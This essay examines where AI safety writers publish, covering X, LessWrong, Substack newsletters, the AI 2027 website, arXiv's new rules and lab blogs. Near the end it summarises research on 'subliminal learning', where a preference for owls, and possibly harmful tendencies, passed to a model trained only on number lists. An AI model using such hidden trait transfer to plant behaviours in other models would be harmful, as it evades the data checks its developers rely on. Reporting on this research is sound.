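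One answer was that X has lower standards, which suit much of what people want to write. LessWrong expects plenty of substance and little noise, and many posts on X are jokes. The user who had asked the question wasn't convinced, because LessWrong already has quick takes and many of Yudkowsky's X posts take real effort. Some have later become full LessWrong posts, including one on universal basic income and poverty. Another participant thought writers already used quick takes to avoid the stricter moderation and harsher judgement that full posts attract, and worried that an even looser section on LessWrong would tempt them to stop writing full posts.

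One frequent poster on X, who mostly replies to other people, said that almost none of these posts would make sense on LessWrong. The replies are more for everyone watching than for the person they answer, and the aim is "convincing the audience" or "correcting the record". The poster found this a little sad but believed it improved public debate. A second participant agreed that ideas from X could end up on LessWrong, but only after a complete rewrite, and found threads copied over from X annoying to read. A third said that a large following brings in money and helps promote a writer's other work.

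These people were describing their own habits or guessing at someone else's, so the thread is weak evidence of Yudkowsky's motives. Still, wanting to persuade onlookers would make sense for him, because he has spent years warning about AI and most of the people he has yet to persuade don't read LessWrong.

When authors move to X, forum users who avoid the site miss their posts. Several users suggested that LessWrong automatically copy posts from selected accounts, or publish a weekly summary of what rationalist writers had posted. Copying would preserve the text, but the conversation would stay on X, and the author would have little reason to answer comments on LessWrong.

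### Does X reward bait and harm thinking?

One participant in the same thread couldn't understand why Yudkowsky was on X at all. They had learned interesting ideas from his early essays, but his X posts left them frustrated and angry at other people. They thought the feed shows each user the quarrel most likely to provoke them, including users who think they are above ordinary political fights.

The discussion then turned to a writer with more than 200,000 followers who often claims to be baffled that people take offence at something. Critics called this bait. They said "I don't understand why people do this" is a familiar way to start an argument, and works best when the confusion looks sincere. A defender answered that an author can know a post will attract attention and still mean every word. The writer may really be confused, the defender said, and X may simply make such people famous.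 The defender also said writers are bad at predicting which posts will spread. A critic replied that somebody who writes ten provocative posts and sees two of them spread knows what they are doing, even if they couldn't predict which two.

The defender is right that popularity doesn't make a statement false or its author dishonest, but that doesn't answer the complaint about the feed. If X gives the biggest audiences to people who are sincerely provocative, readers will still see more provocation and less of everything else.

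There is good evidence that X's For You feed promotes posts that clash with users' values. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared each person's For You feed with their feed of followed accounts. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to be amplified than posts that matched them. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), this happens because people engage more with content they disagree with, and the algorithm counts that engagement as interest. The participants were ordinary users, so the study doesn't show how large the effect is for posts about AI. Forums can amplify disagreement too, as the EA Forum's scandals showed.

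Mick reports that X now labels posts that bait people into replying, sharing or clicking, and that a labelled post should earn no points for the replies it provokes. The switch that controls this rule isn't in the public code, so Mick couldn't confirm that the rule is active. It would catch crude appeals such as "like if you agree" more easily than a sincere remark that infuriates people.

The claim that X damages its users' thinking is harder to test. In another LessWrong discussion, about whether the site's readers should join the debate over AI on Twitter, one person advised everybody to stay away. This person argued that Twitter trains people to seek quick, repeated approval, and that regular readers begin to think in the style of tweets, which are "short, vague, lacking in context, status-driven, reactive". The critic thought this would be worst for alignment researchers, because their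 work depends on thinking clearly. Someone objected that few of the site's readers are alignment researchers and that many would only be giving up idle time. The critic replied that the time didn't matter, because the habits of thought would affect anyone.

An experiment published in *Nature* found that X's algorithmic feed shifted users' policy priorities in a conservative direction and made them more likely to follow conservative activists (Nature Asia, 2026). Moving users from that feed back to a chronological one had little effect, so switching off the ranking later may not help much. But neither this experiment nor the study by Epstein and colleagues measured whether people lose the ability to reason. The evidence for that is still what people say about themselves and each other.

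Other participants thought the risk was manageable for people who write at length, stay polite when opponents are nasty, and don't let Twitter become their main social life. One asked about researchers who do their thinking and writing elsewhere and use Twitter only to share the results. The critic accepted that this was "not as bad", because it avoids the rapid exchange of posts and rewards. But a researcher who never replies gives up the chance to correct the record in front of an audience, which was the best reason anyone had given for being on Twitter.

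## Why do writers publish on Substack or their own websites?

Researchers who use X only to announce finished work must publish it elsewhere. Many people who write about AI safety now do so in newsletters, usually on Substack, and a few projects have launched on their own websites. Some writers wanted their own site before Substack existed. Scott Alexander, for example, had already left LessWrong for a one-man blog. Substack added a mailing list, a way to take payments, and links to other people's newsletters.

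### What a newsletter gives an author

Every issue of a newsletter goes to all its subscribers, however other readers rate it, while a forum post that gets few votes soon drops out of sight. Three issues of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) from October and November had only 16 to 32 likes each but still went to everyone who had signed up.

Writers can also export their subscribers' email addresses from Substack, so if it raised its fees or changed how it displays posts, they could email the same readers through another service. They can't transfer X followers or forum karma to another site.

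Newsletter writers decide who may comment. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, offers commenting on his newsletter Import AI as a benefit for paid subscribers. This probably keeps out spam and casual abuse, but it also means critics have to pay him to disagree publicly in the comments, which they could do for free on a forum.

Writers can recommend each other's newsletters to their subscribers. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends newsletters by Helen Toner, Miles Brundage, Eric Drexler and several others. The recommendations in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter include the campaign group ControlAI, a newsletter on the EU AI Act, and a more technical newsletter by Dan Hendrycks, who also co-writes the Center's newsletter. A recommendation can bring a new writer many readers at once, but only if the recommender has already heard of them.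 On a forum, a few dozen strangers can make a good post more visible by upvoting it, even if none of them knows the writer.

The main drawback of publishing without a forum's votes is that a new newsletter starts with only the people its author can already reach, so even an excellent first issue may go to just 40 people. Substack also favours recent posts, so someone who writes four long-lasting essays a year may do better with an ordinary website.

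### How much money newsletters make

Substack keeps 10 percent of what subscribers pay, according to Sacra's *Justin Gage, founder of Technically, on how Substack earns its 10% take*. Gage's newsletter, which is not about AI safety, had around 49,000 subscribers. Roughly 2,000 of them, or about 4 percent, paid $8 a month or $80 a year. According to Fortune (2021), Substack said that writers could typically expect 5 to 10 percent of free readers to start paying.

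The table applies both rates to three real list sizes, from smallest to largest: a policy newsletter's in December 2024, a news publication's in April 2026, and Gage's. Income is calculated at an assumed price of $80 a year per paying subscriber, after Substack's share but before card fees and tax.

| Subscribers | Yearly income if 4% pay | Yearly income if 10% pay |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | about $9,000 | about $23,000 |
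| 11,000 | about $32,000 | about $79,000 |
| 49,000 | about $141,000 | about $353,000 |

Some Substack writers make more than $500,000 a year, according to the How I Built This episode *Substack* (2025). At Gage's price, that would take almost 7,000 paying readers, which means about 174,000 subscribers if 4 percent of them paid. An AI safety specialist with a few thousand subscribers can't expect to live on subscription income.

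### Why the EA Forum worried about Substack

In *Three lower-cost options for running the EA Forum*, Cheng (2025) considered what would happen if the team stopped developing the software, turned the site into a bulletin board for organisations, or closed it and sent everybody to Reddit. Cheng wrote that Substack had become more important over the previous few years, and that the forum might lose strong writers to it if the site became much worse for authors by comparison. Cheng expected a bulletin board to lose them too, because few people would put effort into a post that drew no votes or comments.

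One commenter thought better forum software would make little difference, because the point of Substack is that writers can sell subscriptions there. The commenter argued that writers who want money will leave however good the forum is, and that those who want to talk to people in effective altruism have little reason to go to a site with a different audience. Another replied that owning the mailing list is also valuable, because it lets a writer do without the platform. A third was glad that the forum didn't resemble Substack, Reddit or Twitter, and saw attempts to "engage" users as attempts to make them compulsive.

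The forum's staff can do very little if money is the main attraction, but they can do more about reach. Cheng reported that people who had stopped using the forum often said they had forgotten it existed and that the team should email them more. The team had only recently started to email users by default when someone mentioned them by name. It had also begun to notify them of new karma immediately instead of in a daily batch. Newsletter subscribers get the next issue even if they have forgotten they subscribed.

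Another participant wrote that for 20 years there had always been one or two sites where isolated people could find others who shared their interests, get feedback, and go on to become researchers. The commenter saw no better successor to the forum. Substack and Twitter together might serve the same purpose, the commenter thought, but people's habits online could change again within a few years.

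Most of the AI safety newsletter writers discussed below don't charge for anything, which makes the disagreement about money easier to judge.

### Who writes the newsletters, and who pays

Zvi Mowshowitz writes Don't Worry About the Vase, which is now mainly about AI. He publishes about five posts a week, including a long news digest that covers new models, their uses and harms, and arguments about catastrophic risk. A paid subscription unlocks nothing, and he asks people to buy one only if they want to give him money and can afford to. He says the payments motivate him and help him justify the time he spends writing.

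He also works as a consultant for $1,000 an hour, with a two-hour minimum, and charges half that for some non-commercial projects. Two hours at the full rate bring in about as much as 28 subscriptions at Gage's price. Mowshowitz doesn't state his subscriber total when he describes the newsletter. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists Don't Worry About the Vase as having hundreds of paying subscribers, which is too vague to estimate his subscription income.

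Transformer is a news publication about the power and politics of AI, for people who make decisions about it. Its editor, Shakeel Hashim, worked for the Economist and later ran communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism publishes it, and Coefficient Giving provides most of the money. The editors say that funders do not choose, review or influence stories, and that they disclose the connection when they report on a funder. This matters to readers because Coefficient Giving also pays for much of the AI safety work that Transformer's journalists might write about.

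Transformer relaunched in September 2025 and sends subscribers two or three emails a week, according to Hashim's *Welcome to Transformer 2.0*. It had over 11,000 subscribers by April and wanted more than 20,000 by the end of the year, or about 1,000 new subscribers a month, according to its April advertisement for a head of audience (Transformer, 2026). It was already paying for advertising on LinkedIn, and it offered the head of audience, who would lead its growth, a salary of £62,000 to £78,000 in Britain. A researcher who writes in the evenings can't spend that much to attract readers.

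Dean Ball founded Hyperdimensional, a newsletter about technology and government, the day after he missed out on what he called a dream job. He had managed research teams at think tanks but had no formal background in policy writing. In *One Down, Many To Go* (2024), he wrote that he had concluded the only way to build a career writing about AI policy was to do it every week, "in a medium I alone controlled". He started with 40 subscribers in January 2024 and had more than 3,200 by December, after 58 posts. Ball later worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and is now a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. All his posts are free, though readers can pay to support him.

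Ball's newsletter probably helped his career, but he had also spent a decade around think tanks and knew people who ran them. His opinions might also have made a forum suit him less. He began writing because the "doom narratives" of 2023 alarmed him and he feared that governments would use AI as a pretext to control computing. On LessWrong, he would have needed votes from many people who believed the narratives he was attacking.

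Redwood Research, a Berkeley non-profit that studies the risks of powerful AI and ways to reduce them, collects its staff's work on a blog and releases narrated versions as a podcast. Forethought's list of recommendations puts the blog under the name of Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood. Readers who find it there see his name before those of the other researchers, so a group's blog may do more for the reputation of the group and its leader than for that of a junior author.

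The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, publishes its newsletter every two weeks for readers with no technical background. The group's director, Hendrycks, shares the byline with Laura Hiscott.

None of these writers and organisations depends on paywall income. Their money comes from grants, salaries or clients, and a newsletter can help them get all three by making its author known to funders, employers and potential clients. The commenter who said that writers go to Substack for money was therefore partly right, though the money mostly doesn't come from subscriptions. Blog posts can also be influential in AI safety. A reporter wrote in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that long, dense posts carry more weight in the field than mainstream media, as do private meetings and money.

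### Copies on LessWrong

Mowshowitz told LessWrong users in *The Best of Don't Worry About the Vase* (2023) that the primary version of his writing was on Substack and that LessWrong had a full copy. He was still posting there in October 2026, when a podcast that narrates LessWrong posts released his weekly update and a piece on OpenAI's new mathematics (Zvi, 2026). He gets a mailing list from Substack and a large audience of potential subscribers from LessWrong, and copying the posts takes him little effort.

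Others copy less of their writing to LessWrong. Peter Wildeford, a policy writer who posts there as Peter Hurford, has used the forum to link to a list of AI policy jobs on his Substack. He also recommended his review of a book about superintelligence and asked for more opinions from "smart LessWrong readers". Newsletter subscribers can comment too, but they are less likely than LessWrong readers to include a specialist who will check, for example, an estimate of how long a data centre takes to build.

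Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, commented on a popular essay by Scott Alexander about detecting dishonesty in AI systems, then republished the comment in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* because he thought forum readers might be interested. Without the second copy, people who followed alignment research only on the forums would have missed his technical objection.

### *AI 2027*, a work with its own website

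The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* on a dedicated website in April 2025. The scenario describes, in dated episodes, how AI systems might overtake people within a few years. Scott Alexander helped write it, and Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, designed and built the site.

The scenario had more than 9 million views by the end of the year, according to Lightcone Infrastructure. Lightcone also estimated that around 100 million people had read or watched something about it in news stories, social media posts and videos. It reported hundreds of news stories in more than a dozen languages, and said the US vice president had read the scenario.

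The page-view figure is more reliable because web software counts views, though imperfectly, while the 100 million is Lightcone's own best guess. The two most popular videos together had about 13 million views, so most of the total must come from smaller videos, articles and posts whose audiences are hard to count and certainly overlap. Lightcone published both figures while asking for about $2 million in donations, which gave it a reason to present its work as widely seen. Its appeal was otherwise fairly candid. Lightcone considered the scenario's timelines too short and said it was not obvious that all the attention had done good.

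Visitors spent 745,423 hours on the *AI 2027* site in 2025, up to the time of the appeal. That is roughly nine minutes for each of its about 5 million users, and reading the whole scenario takes far longer, so some people must have read every word while many others left almost at once. The total is larger than the 578,733 hours that 80,000 Hours gave for all its content in its latest impact report, and a large part of the 80,000 Hours figure came from its own video about *AI 2027*.

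The project cost roughly $750,000, or about 15 cents per user of the site, and Lightcone and the AI Futures Project shared the cost. To show that this was cheap, Lightcone calculated that buying 10 million page views through advertising, at $2 a click, would have cost about $20 million. It also calculated that running ads on the site would have earned about $20,000. A free work on its own website can therefore reach people very cheaply, but donors have to fund it.

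Lightcone claimed around 30 percent of the credit for the scenario's impact and gave the rest to the AI Futures Project and Alexander. It argued that the design greatly affected how far the work spread and that no other team could have done as well. Many groups have since asked Lightcone for similar websites, so they evidently thought the design had helped, but their requests don't show how many readers a plainer page would have drawn. Later in 2025, Lightcone built the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book from MIRI, and claimed only about 7 percent of the credit for that.

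An unknown researcher couldn't easily copy the launch of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had written on LessWrong for years, and Alexander had one of the largest audiences of any writer connected with the site. They brought the reputations they had built on forums and blogs to a new website, and they had professional designers and several hundred thousand dollars in funding.

### How LessWrong brought bloggers back

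Lightcone has responded to the growth of newsletters by inviting their writers to LessOnline, its annual conference for bloggers. The 2025 conference had over 600 participants and made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000. The writers who attend include Yudkowsky, Alexander and Mowshowitz.

In November 2025 Lightcone also ran Inkhaven, a residency at its Berkeley campus that was behind that month's jump in LessWrong posts. The 41 participants paid to attend and had to publish a blog post every day. They wrote about 212 of the 748 posts that appeared on LessWrong that month, and did better than other authors on every measure Lightcone reported.

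| LessWrong posts, November 2025 | By Inkhaven residents | By everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 212 | 536 |
| Average karma | 50 | 27.8 |
| Posts in the month's top 20 | 11 | 9 |
| Share of posts that reached the top 20 | 5.2% | 1.7% |

The residents wrote 28 percent of the posts and received about 42 percent of the karma. Lightcone said a resident's post was about twice as likely as anyone else's to reach the top 20, but its own counts give a ratio closer to three. It concluded that the residents' posts were probably substantially better on average, even though a daily deadline ought to produce some weak ones.

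The figures don't prove that bloggers write better than other people. Forty-one people publishing every day for 30 days would produce 1,230 posts, and only 212 of those, about one in six, went on LessWrong. If residents posted their best pieces on LessWrong and the weaker ones only on their own blogs, they would have scored well on the forum even if their average work was ordinary. The other LessWrong authors that month didn't have so many extra posts to choose from.

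The residents were also unusual in caring enough about writing to pay for a month of it, and some had readers before they arrived. They lived alongside each other and Lightcone's staff, and probably read and voted for each other's posts more than strangers would have. Because established users' votes count for more, a few friendly readers could visibly raise a post's score.

A few very popular posts can also inflate an average. If nine posts get 20 karma each and a tenth gets 320, the average is 50, although nine of the ten scored below the 27.8 that other authors averaged. The residents' 11 posts in the top 20 suggest that a few big successes did raise their average, but we can't tell by how much without knowing the typical post's score. Karma also depends on how many people a subject interests, so a technical alignment post that 30 specialists value may score below an entertaining essay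 with wider appeal.

Lightcone could test its conclusion by comparing the scores of the residents' LessWrong posts before, during and after November. If their posts already averaged 50 before November, the residency attracted good writers but didn't improve them. If their scores rose during the month and stayed higher afterwards, daily practice would be a more likely explanation.

At least one reader thought Inkhaven improved the site. The reader wrote that before the residency, the front page had begun to feel "corporate" and most of the interesting discussion had moved into quick takes. During the residency, it moved back to full posts on a wider range of subjects, and the reader hoped the residents would keep posting daily after they left.

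## Why put research on arXiv or a lab blog instead of a forum?

Academics who study alignment usually search for papers rather than forum posts. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied what alignment researchers mean by "human values". They chose four papers with more than 1,000 Google Scholar citations each, then used the academic search engine Semantic Scholar to collect 576 papers that cited them. They ranked these by citations and kept the 94 that dealt seriously with values. One of the four starting papers was a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences by Paul Christiano and others. A search like this would almost certainly miss Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like*, because he published it on a forum.

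In a 2022 LessWrong post, one writer argued that many posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum could easily go on arXiv as well, where more people would find, read and cite them. Citations then attract more readers, because people are more willing to open a paper that others have already used. A commenter who had written evidence summaries for companies and governments reported almost always leaving out work that wasn't in Google Scholar or similar indexes.

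Others added that machine-learning researchers find a preprint easier to cite than a forum post, and can read it without first forming an opinion of LessWrong. A preprint also protects the author's credit, because few colleagues will notice if an academic borrows an idea from a forum without citing it.

The best example in the discussion was a paper on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim at it. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, wrote the original post, and David Manheim pushed to turn it into a paper. The paper got seven citations in its first year and about 50 more by the time of the discussion. Nobody knows how many people would have cited the post without the paper.

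### What it costs to turn a post into a paper

According to the 2022 post, submitting a paper to arXiv could take less than an hour if the text already looked like a paper. A mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv wrote that it usually took under 15 minutes. But most forum posts don't look like papers, and people who had converted one said it took much more work.

| Original work | Reported effort to turn it into a preprint |
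|---|---|
| Text already in the form of a paper | Under an hour |
| Report on a large modelling project | A few dozen hours of editing, costing about $2,000 |
| Post on Goodhart's law | About 100 hours |
| Post on why people study the theory of rational agents | 89 hours by one author and 20 to 60 by another |

The last post took less than 20 hours to write, by its author's guess, so the conversion took at least five times as long. Some of that time improved the work. Manheim, who put in the 20 to 60 hours, thought the extra explanation, the figures and the citations were valuable, but saw no benefit in the more scholarly tone or in struggling with margins in LaTeX, the typesetting program that arXiv prefers.

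arXiv can also turn down a finished paper. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, had written a LessWrong post on grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later learns the general rule behind them. He printed the post to a PDF and submitted it. The moderators rejected it as a "blog post". He then had it typeset properly in LaTeX, and they rejected that too, without a reason. According to another commenter, one of arXiv's own moderators had a good opinion of the content. Nanda and several co-authors later rewrote the work as a full paper, which arXiv accepted in January 2023 and a leading machine-learning conference accepted soon afterwards.

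Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, paid someone to convert his series of posts on brain-like AI into a PDF. arXiv rejected it. He didn't know why, but guessed it might have been the single-column layout, the casual tone and funny pictures, or the mixture of subjects. He put it on OSF, another repository, instead.

One commenter suggested that a post that took less than 300 hours probably doesn't belong on arXiv. They said moderators had warned professors that they would probably reject work at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project. The 300-hour rule seems too strict, because Manheim estimated that the Goodhart post had taken far less specific work than that, though it drew on much earlier thinking. Another commenter claimed that arXiv was hostile to independent researchers without a PhD. But Manheim had posted there without an affiliation and had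 never had trouble, even with one paper that he now considered "poorly researched garbage".

### Krueger's case for academic publishing

In early 2023, David Krueger, a machine-learning academic then at the University of Cambridge, described urging AI safety researchers outside universities to write up their work properly and submit it to machine-learning conferences. They replied that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. He pointed out that they couldn't know which strangers might have useful expertise, and that rapid progress in AI was making other machine-learning researchers take the risks more seriously. They then said that they didn't know how to write such papers, and finally that nobody had the time or the motivation. Krueger concluded that funders should perhaps make funding conditional on work that outsiders can read and assess.

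Krueger also suggested, more cynically, that researchers who don't publish build a "moat" around their subject, because newcomers have to talk to them and more skilled competitors are less likely to show that their work is wrong. Several people objected that anybody could read the Alignment Forum for free, while many journals charge for access. Krueger replied that the researchers' behaviour created a moat, but that he wasn't accusing anyone of wanting one.

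Byrnes defended the researchers. Preparing a conference paper takes time away from research, and he thought that for some people and projects it would cut useful progress by half or more, especially if they started choosing problems that reviewers would like. He also said that academics do read blogs. Machine-learning researchers often publish a blog post alongside a paper because the post is easier to read. After two years of full-time alignment work without a peer-reviewed paper on it, he was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than if he had spent the same effort on journal articles. He sometimes wrote to a paper's author and learned that he might be the first person to have read it in detail, apart from close collaborators and the journal's referees.

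Manheim replied that Byrnes was unusually good at approaching people and had a PhD, which many forum writers lack. He also thought researchers were doing the wrong calculation. Suppose a conversion takes an author 150 hours and saves 40 readers five hours each. The readers save 200 hours in total, so the field gains 50, but the author loses 150 and may get little in return. Authors who consider only what they themselves gain and lose will publish too rarely.

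Byrnes thought that incentives already led researchers to put too much effort into publications, which bring them jobs, grants and status. This is true in universities, but it was much less true of the people Krueger had in mind, whose funders read the forums and didn't ask for papers.

Someone with a background in philosophy or science showed LessWrong articles to machine-learning researchers. Some said they had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others couldn't connect the argument to code or mathematics well enough to call it wrong. A mainstream machine-learning researcher said they often found LessWrong posts harder to understand than academic papers. These accounts are anecdotal, but the people who gave them had no obvious reason to dislike the forum.

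The economist Robin Hanson is a counterexample. He has written about 100 academic publications and around 3,000 blog posts, and one commenter who had followed him for almost 20 years thought the posts had clearly had more influence. The commenter argued that few of the people Hanson had influenced could name his first paper on prediction markets. But Hanson was also a professor, so his blog readers had some assurance that he could meet academic standards when he wanted to.

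By the end, the two sides weren't very far apart. Manheim recommended starting with a preprint, which avoids most of the burden of peer review, and Byrnes agreed that some communication with outsiders was worthwhile. In a later comment on Krueger's post, a reader said the field had moved significantly towards academic publishing over the previous two years.

### Getting past arXiv's endorsers and moderators

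A preprint is a low-effort compromise only if arXiv will accept it, and arXiv has become much stricter since that debate. New authors need an endorsement before submitting their first paper in a subject area. The advice in the 2022 post was to register with an academic email address, which was often enough to get an endorsement automatically. Since 21 January 2026, an institutional address alone has not been enough. In mathematics, according to arXiv's page *Math Endorsement*, automatic endorsement requires both an institutional address and a previous paper, submitted by a co-author, that the person has claimed as their own.

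Everyone else needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. The newcomer sends the endorser a six-character code, and the endorser enters it on a form and votes for or against. One positive vote is enough. Endorsers must have written a certain number of papers in the area that were submitted to arXiv between three months and five years ago. They should know the newcomer or look at the paper, but they don't have to check that it is correct.

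Newcomers to the Alignment Forum also depended on existing members, but they could get those members' attention by replying to them on LessWrong. arXiv has no comment section. It advises newcomers to ask someone they know, such as a thesis supervisor, or to look up researchers whose papers they have cited, and it considers mass emails to possible endorsers inappropriate. A self-taught researcher may therefore still need a forum, or X, to meet an endorser.

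Volunteer moderators with advanced degrees in the subject then look at each paper. They can decline work they think lacks originality or significance, and the rules specifically mention course projects and research proposals, but they don't provide peer review or feedback. Authors can appeal, though arXiv sometimes won't consider an appeal until a journal has accepted the paper.

### Reviews and position papers

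Since 31 October 2025, arXiv has only considered computer science review articles and position papers that have passed peer review at a journal or conference, a rule it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025). A review summarises other people's research, while a position paper argues for an opinion. According to The Decoder, authors must submit proof of acceptance, and papers without it will probably be rejected. HKUST Library quotes arXiv's explanation that language models had made papers "fast and easy to write", particularly those with no new results.

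arXiv had published no figures to support that explanation, so Elazar and Antoniak (2026) tested it in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written*. They used a language model to classify papers, based on their titles and abstracts, as reviews or other research, counting position papers as reviews. The model did well on papers they had labelled by hand. They then used two detectors to estimate how many papers in each group were AI-written.

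One of the detectors wrongly flagged 13.1 percent of computer science reviews from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed, as AI-written. Elazar and Antoniak corrected for these false positives. As a rough illustration, suppose a detector catches every AI-written review but also flags 13.1 percent of the human-written ones. If it flags 30 percent of a new batch, the true AI-written share is about 19 percent, because (30 − 13.1) ÷ (100 − 13.1) ≈ 0.19.

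After the correction, the AI-written share of computer science reviews rose from 12.9 percent in 2023 to 28.2 percent in 2025, while the share for other papers rose from 6.2 to 18.9 percent. arXiv was therefore right that reviews were more often AI-written. But authors submit far fewer reviews than other papers, so Elazar and Antoniak estimated that AI-written papers of other kinds, which the new rule doesn't cover, were almost six times as numerous as AI-written reviews.

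The rule also affects some subjects much more than others. These are five of the ten categories that Elazar and Antoniak compared.

| arXiv category | Reviews and position papers | AI-written papers |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and Society | 49.2% | 20.2% |
| Artificial Intelligence | 15.8% | 13.0% |
| Cryptography and Security | 15.2% | 13.8% |
| Computation and Language | 9.4% | 8.8% |
| Machine Learning | 5.7% | 9.9% |

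In 2022, a commenter on LessWrong recommended arXiv's Computers and Society category for conceptual and philosophical pieces about alignment, and Machine Learning for most technical ones. A researcher with a new experiment on a language model can still post to arXiv much as before. Someone who wants to argue that a whole approach to alignment will fail now has to get the paper accepted by a conference first. Forums have always suited that sort of essay. arXiv should lose fewer papers than the table suggests, because some of these papers had already passed peer review and would still qualify.

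### The limit on submissions and the ban on unchecked AI text

In October 2026 arXiv also limited each person to two new submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anybody could write papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few people far above it. Monthly submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Boboris called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

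The limit applies only to the person who submits the paper, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expected large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. Few safety researchers write more than two papers a month, but a research group that has one assistant upload everything would need to change how it submits papers.

Submissions rose again in the first month of the limit, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Most of the increase came from October being a day longer than September. The daily average rose only 1 percent, from about 1,345 to 1,360, whereas doubling in two years requires about 3 percent a month. The limit may have slowed growth slightly, but one month is too little to tell.

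Avasthi (2026), who supports open science, objected that the limit ties how much science gets published to how much time volunteer moderators have. Researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days, and Avasthi considers the work still human science because people choose the questions and judge the answers. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, which matters most for work that looks unusual to moderators, like the grokking post that arXiv rejected twice. Avasthi acknowledged the pressure on arXiv, where submissions in the artificial intelligence category had grown more than sixfold in two years.

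arXiv does allow authors to use AI. They have to report any significant use, may not list a chatbot as an author, and are responsible for everything in the paper. Authors who don't check the output now risk a one-year suspension. CERN Courier (2026) quotes arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, who set the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples are references to papers that don't exist, or a leftover note from the chatbot telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on so many papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

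Paul Ginsparg, who built arXiv in 1991, told Singh (2025) that he saw language models as "an existential threat to the entire enterprise". Language models are also a problem for LessWrong's moderators.

### SocArXiv's pause on papers about AI

SocArXiv, a separate preprint site for social science, went further in November 2025 and stopped accepting new submissions about AI models, tests of them, or theories about the future of AI. It made exceptions for papers that a peer-reviewed journal had accepted, and considered empirical studies of AI's effects on society case by case. Cohen (2026), who directs the site, wrote that the pause lasted about three months and was meant to relieve the moderators and encourage authors to publish elsewhere.

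The policy that replaced it in March 2026 lets authors use language models for translation, copy-editing, literature searches and data analysis if they disclose it, but they can't use AI-generated paragraphs word for word. SocArXiv also rejects superficial "proposed framework" papers with big claims, whether a person or a machine wrote them. It treats grand theories, fanciful equations and many short sections with bullet points as warning signs. Moderators rely on their own judgement rather than automatic detectors.

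A careful forum essay about how advanced AI might change society could easily have two or three of those features. Cohen acknowledged the trade-off, writing that SocArXiv wasn't trying to monopolise the distribution of social science and was happy for some work to go elsewhere.

### Lab blogs

Staff at the big AI companies can avoid all of this by publishing on their employer's website. Google DeepMind's safety researchers have had a blog on Medium since 2018. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, started a site for its long papers in 2021. Anthropic's alignment team opened a separate blog in late 2024 for research notes and early findings that don't justify a full paper. OpenAI started a similar blog in December 2025.

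These blogs suit results that would otherwise go into a forum post, such as a small experiment or an unfinished idea. Employees and their collaborators, including people on company fellowships, write the posts, so an outsider can't simply submit one. Readers can't vote a post down either. Anthropic's alignment blog has no comment section, so anyone who disagrees with a post has to say so on X, on LessWrong or in their own paper. Anthropic's interpretability team has sometimes made up for this by inviting outside researchers to comment on a draft or replicate the results, and publishing their responses with the paper.

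A company also decides what its researchers may publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal vetting and placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Readers of a lab blog can't tell what the company held back. Smart and colleagues quote a critic who thinks commercial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise".

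Still, academics take work from these companies seriously. All four papers that Smart and colleagues started from had authors at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, and the two from Anthropic became standard references as preprints.

### One result in four places

Researchers often use more than one of these venues. In July 2025 a group that included members of Anthropic's fellowship programme reported a result they called subliminal learning. They told a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers, which never mentioned owls. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. Harmful tendencies could pass between models in the same way. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models didn't come from the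 same original.

The arXiv preprint had the full experiments, the checks for hidden references to owls in the data, and a mathematical proof. The proof shows that if two models start out identical, a small enough step of training the second on the first's output can't move it further from the first, whatever the output is about. Specialists needed this version to look for mistakes or cite the work.

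Anthropic's alignment blog published a short summary with the main graphs, linking the result to the company's name. On X, Owain Evans, one of the senior authors, explained it in a series of short, easy-to-follow posts, starting with the owls and the numbers. The LessWrong version was close to the blog's summary, but readers could question the authors in the comments.

Within weeks, another group of researchers posted a possible explanation on LessWrong. They suggested that when a model becomes more likely to produce the word "owl", it also becomes slightly more likely to produce certain numbers, and that training on those numbers makes "owl" more likely. To test this, they told a model that it loved the number 087, and it became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

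## Does promotion on X make a paper more cited?

Papers that get attention on X collect more citations than papers that don't. It is hard to tell how much of the difference the attention causes, because an exciting paper would attract both posts and citations. Studies that compare closely similar papers estimate a large effect in computer science. The randomised trials, which choose by chance which papers to post about, come from medicine and biology, and most found no clear gain in citations.

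### Two accounts that pick out new papers

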